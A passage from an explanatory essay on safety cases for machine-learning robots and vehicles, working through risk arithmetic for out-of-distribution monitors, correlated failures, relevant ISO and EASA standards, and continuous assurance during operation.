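0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or 4.0 harmful episodes per 10,000.

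With the monitor, it is

0.0004 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.000184, or about 1.8 per 10,000.

Events that the detector misses account for 1.6 of this remaining risk, and failures of the fallback account for 0.24. Even a perfect fallback would leave a risk of 1.6. Raising timely detection from 60% to 90% would reduce the total to 0.76. A full safety case would also have to add harm in familiar episodes, including any harm from false alarms.

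Engineers can estimate the last three numbers from experiments, at least for the faults they choose to simulate. They can't estimate the first this way, because no experiment measures how often unanticipated events will occur. The total risk is proportional to that frequency. If unfamiliar events occur in 1 of 100 episodes, the monitor still removes 54% of the harm, but the remaining risk is 18 per 10,000.

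Engineers can at least work backwards from the risk they are willing to accept. If the limit is 2 per 10,000, the most frequent unfamiliar events they can tolerate are

0.0002 / (0.4 × 0.46) ≈ 0.0011, or about 1 in 920 episodes.

The safety case can then state this rate openly as an assumption.

Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent. Suppose half of the unfamiliar events are odd-looking objects, which cause harm 10% of the time and which the detector catches 95% of the time. The other half are hidden changes, such as a box that is heavier than it looks, which cause harm 70% of the time and which the detector catches 25% of the time. The average harm rate is still 40% and the average detection rate is still 60%, but the remaining risk is 2.8 per 10,000 instead of 1.8. If the two harm rates were swapped, the remaining risk would be 0.9 per 10,000.

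*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) describes a similar problem in an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. Murky water can make its obstacle detector miss an obstacle, report one that isn't there or misjudge the distance. Because these errors share a cause, engineers can't just multiply their probabilities. The same applies to a second monitor added as a precaution. If two monitors each miss 10% of events independently, 1% of events get past both. If murky water makes both fail together, as many as 10% can.

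### What the standards ask for

Carmakers face the same uncertainty about rare scenarios. The older road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken component or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Haider and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 calls for acceptance criteria for each safety goal and allows some risk to remain. Manufacturers therefore don't have to list every unsafe scenario, as long as they show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough and keep looking for them after release.

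Haider and colleagues find the standard vague about how to uncover such scenarios and what criteria should apply to particular learning methods. They propose OOD detection as part of the answer. They argue that if it ensures the agent acts only in situations comparable to training, one can reason about safety across the whole operating domain, including unknown harmful scenarios. But this would require a detector that misses nothing, and they concede that in complex domains some unknown inputs will always go undetected.

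A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to ISO (2024), it describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods. It was published in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, not a full international standard, and ISO now lists it as "to be revised". The catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, which reproduces ISO's entry, dates that status to 10 February 2026 and lists two preliminary projects for a revised version in separate parts as abandoned.

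European aviation rules for AI are still at the proposal stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a notice on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA explains that the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA also invited comments on the third issue of its AI concept paper until 12 August 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still called that issue "proposed".

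### Updating the case during operation

A safety case written before release rests partly on guesses, and operating the system provides evidence about some of them. *Continuous assurance* means collecting that evidence and revising the argument accordingly. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan for this by deciding what happens immediately after an alarm, who assesses its importance and how to correct the cause. If a change in conditions is confirmed, developers may have to retrain both the policy and the detector, and revise the ODD and the safety case.

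With the invented numbers, the safety case assumed that unfamiliar events occur in at most 1 of 920 episodes, so in 5,000 episodes the robot should meet about five and the detector should catch around three. Suppose the log instead contains 12 alarms that people have confirmed as unfamiliar events. Even if the detector missed none, the rate is 1 in 417 and the calculated risk is 4.4 per 10,000, more than twice the limit. The operators should restrict the robot's use until engineers have dealt with the causes, even if nobody has been hurt.

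A log may show few alarms because little has changed or because the detector cannot sense the relevant change. Operators therefore need other records, such as damage reports and checks of randomly chosen episodes.

Ruchkin and colleagues propose making some of these updates while the machine is running. Before deployment, engineers prove that the underwater vehicle will complete its mission safely under certain assumptions, for instance that it responds to commands as modelled. During the mission, monitors estimate the probability that each assumption still holds. Another program combines these estimates, taking into account that some assumptions matter only at certain times. For example, how often the vehicle overlooks obstacles doesn't matter while it is reporting one. If the estimates are accurate and cover every assumption that could fail, the combined estimate is a lower bound on the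 probability that the mission is safe. The vehicle may still be safe when the bound is low, because a false assumption doesn't always lead to an accident. The paper describes a plan and reports no results.

Frequent updates can also create new problems. Hodge and colleagues point out that if a detector keeps learning after release, its behavior may drift further from what its designers intended.

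### Whether the specification problem has only moved

One objection to this whole approach is that engineers turned to monitoring because they could not specify safe behaviour completely, but now they have to specify the monitor. Goodloe, of NASA, makes a related point in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, which is that testing, mathematical proof and runtime monitoring all need an *actionable specification*, a requirement precise enough to check. A monitor can check whether a drone has stayed within a marked boundary, but not whether an image classifier was right to call a bird a bluebird.

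The boundary is also a partial answer to the objection. A few coordinates are enough to describe it, whereas a complete account of how to fly safely would be enormous. Like other rules about outcomes, it also covers causes that nobody has thought of. Goodloe notes that engineers can sometimes specify a safe limit for the system around a learned component even if they cannot specify the component itself. In such cases, specifying the limit is a much smaller problem than specifying the component.

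The objection is stronger against OOD detectors, since their designers' choices of measurements and thresholds leave some dangers undetected. For example, the improved monitor of Eilers and colleagues measures disagreement between agents. Agents may disagree simply because two routes are equally good, so the monitor subtracts the disagreement that would occur if a familiar obstacle replaced the unfamiliar one. This requires identifying the unfamiliar obstacle first, which is much of what a detector is supposed to do. The researchers supplied that information in their experiment and left a general way of finding a suitable comparison to future work.

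Short specifications can also contain mistakes. Imrie and colleagues' printed reward formula subtracts a negative cost, so taken literally it would reward the vehicle for collisions. Their formal requirements swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, which means a collision must occur in at least 60% of missions. The sensible test results suggest that these errors are only in the paper, but similar errors in a working monitor could make it enforce the wrong rule.

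A safety case can still justify limited use if it claims less. For example, it might claim only that a robot may run 500 episodes in one warehouse, behind a barrier that keeps people out, with a scale that rejects heavy boxes. With the barrier in place, an accident would damage goods instead of injuring someone. The scale replaces a hidden danger with a weight limit that a simple monitor can check. With the invented numbers, the expected number of harmful episodes is 0.09, or 0.9 if unfamiliar events are ten times as common as assumed. An operator who can tolerate losing a load or two can accept this risk without knowing the true rate.

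This reasoning does not carry over to a system that could kill many people in a single accident, because capping the number of episodes helps little when even one failure is unacceptable. Limiting use also means the robot can't be useful outside its stated conditions. A successful trial supports only a modest extension of use. After 500 episodes without harm, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 60 per 10,000 episodes.
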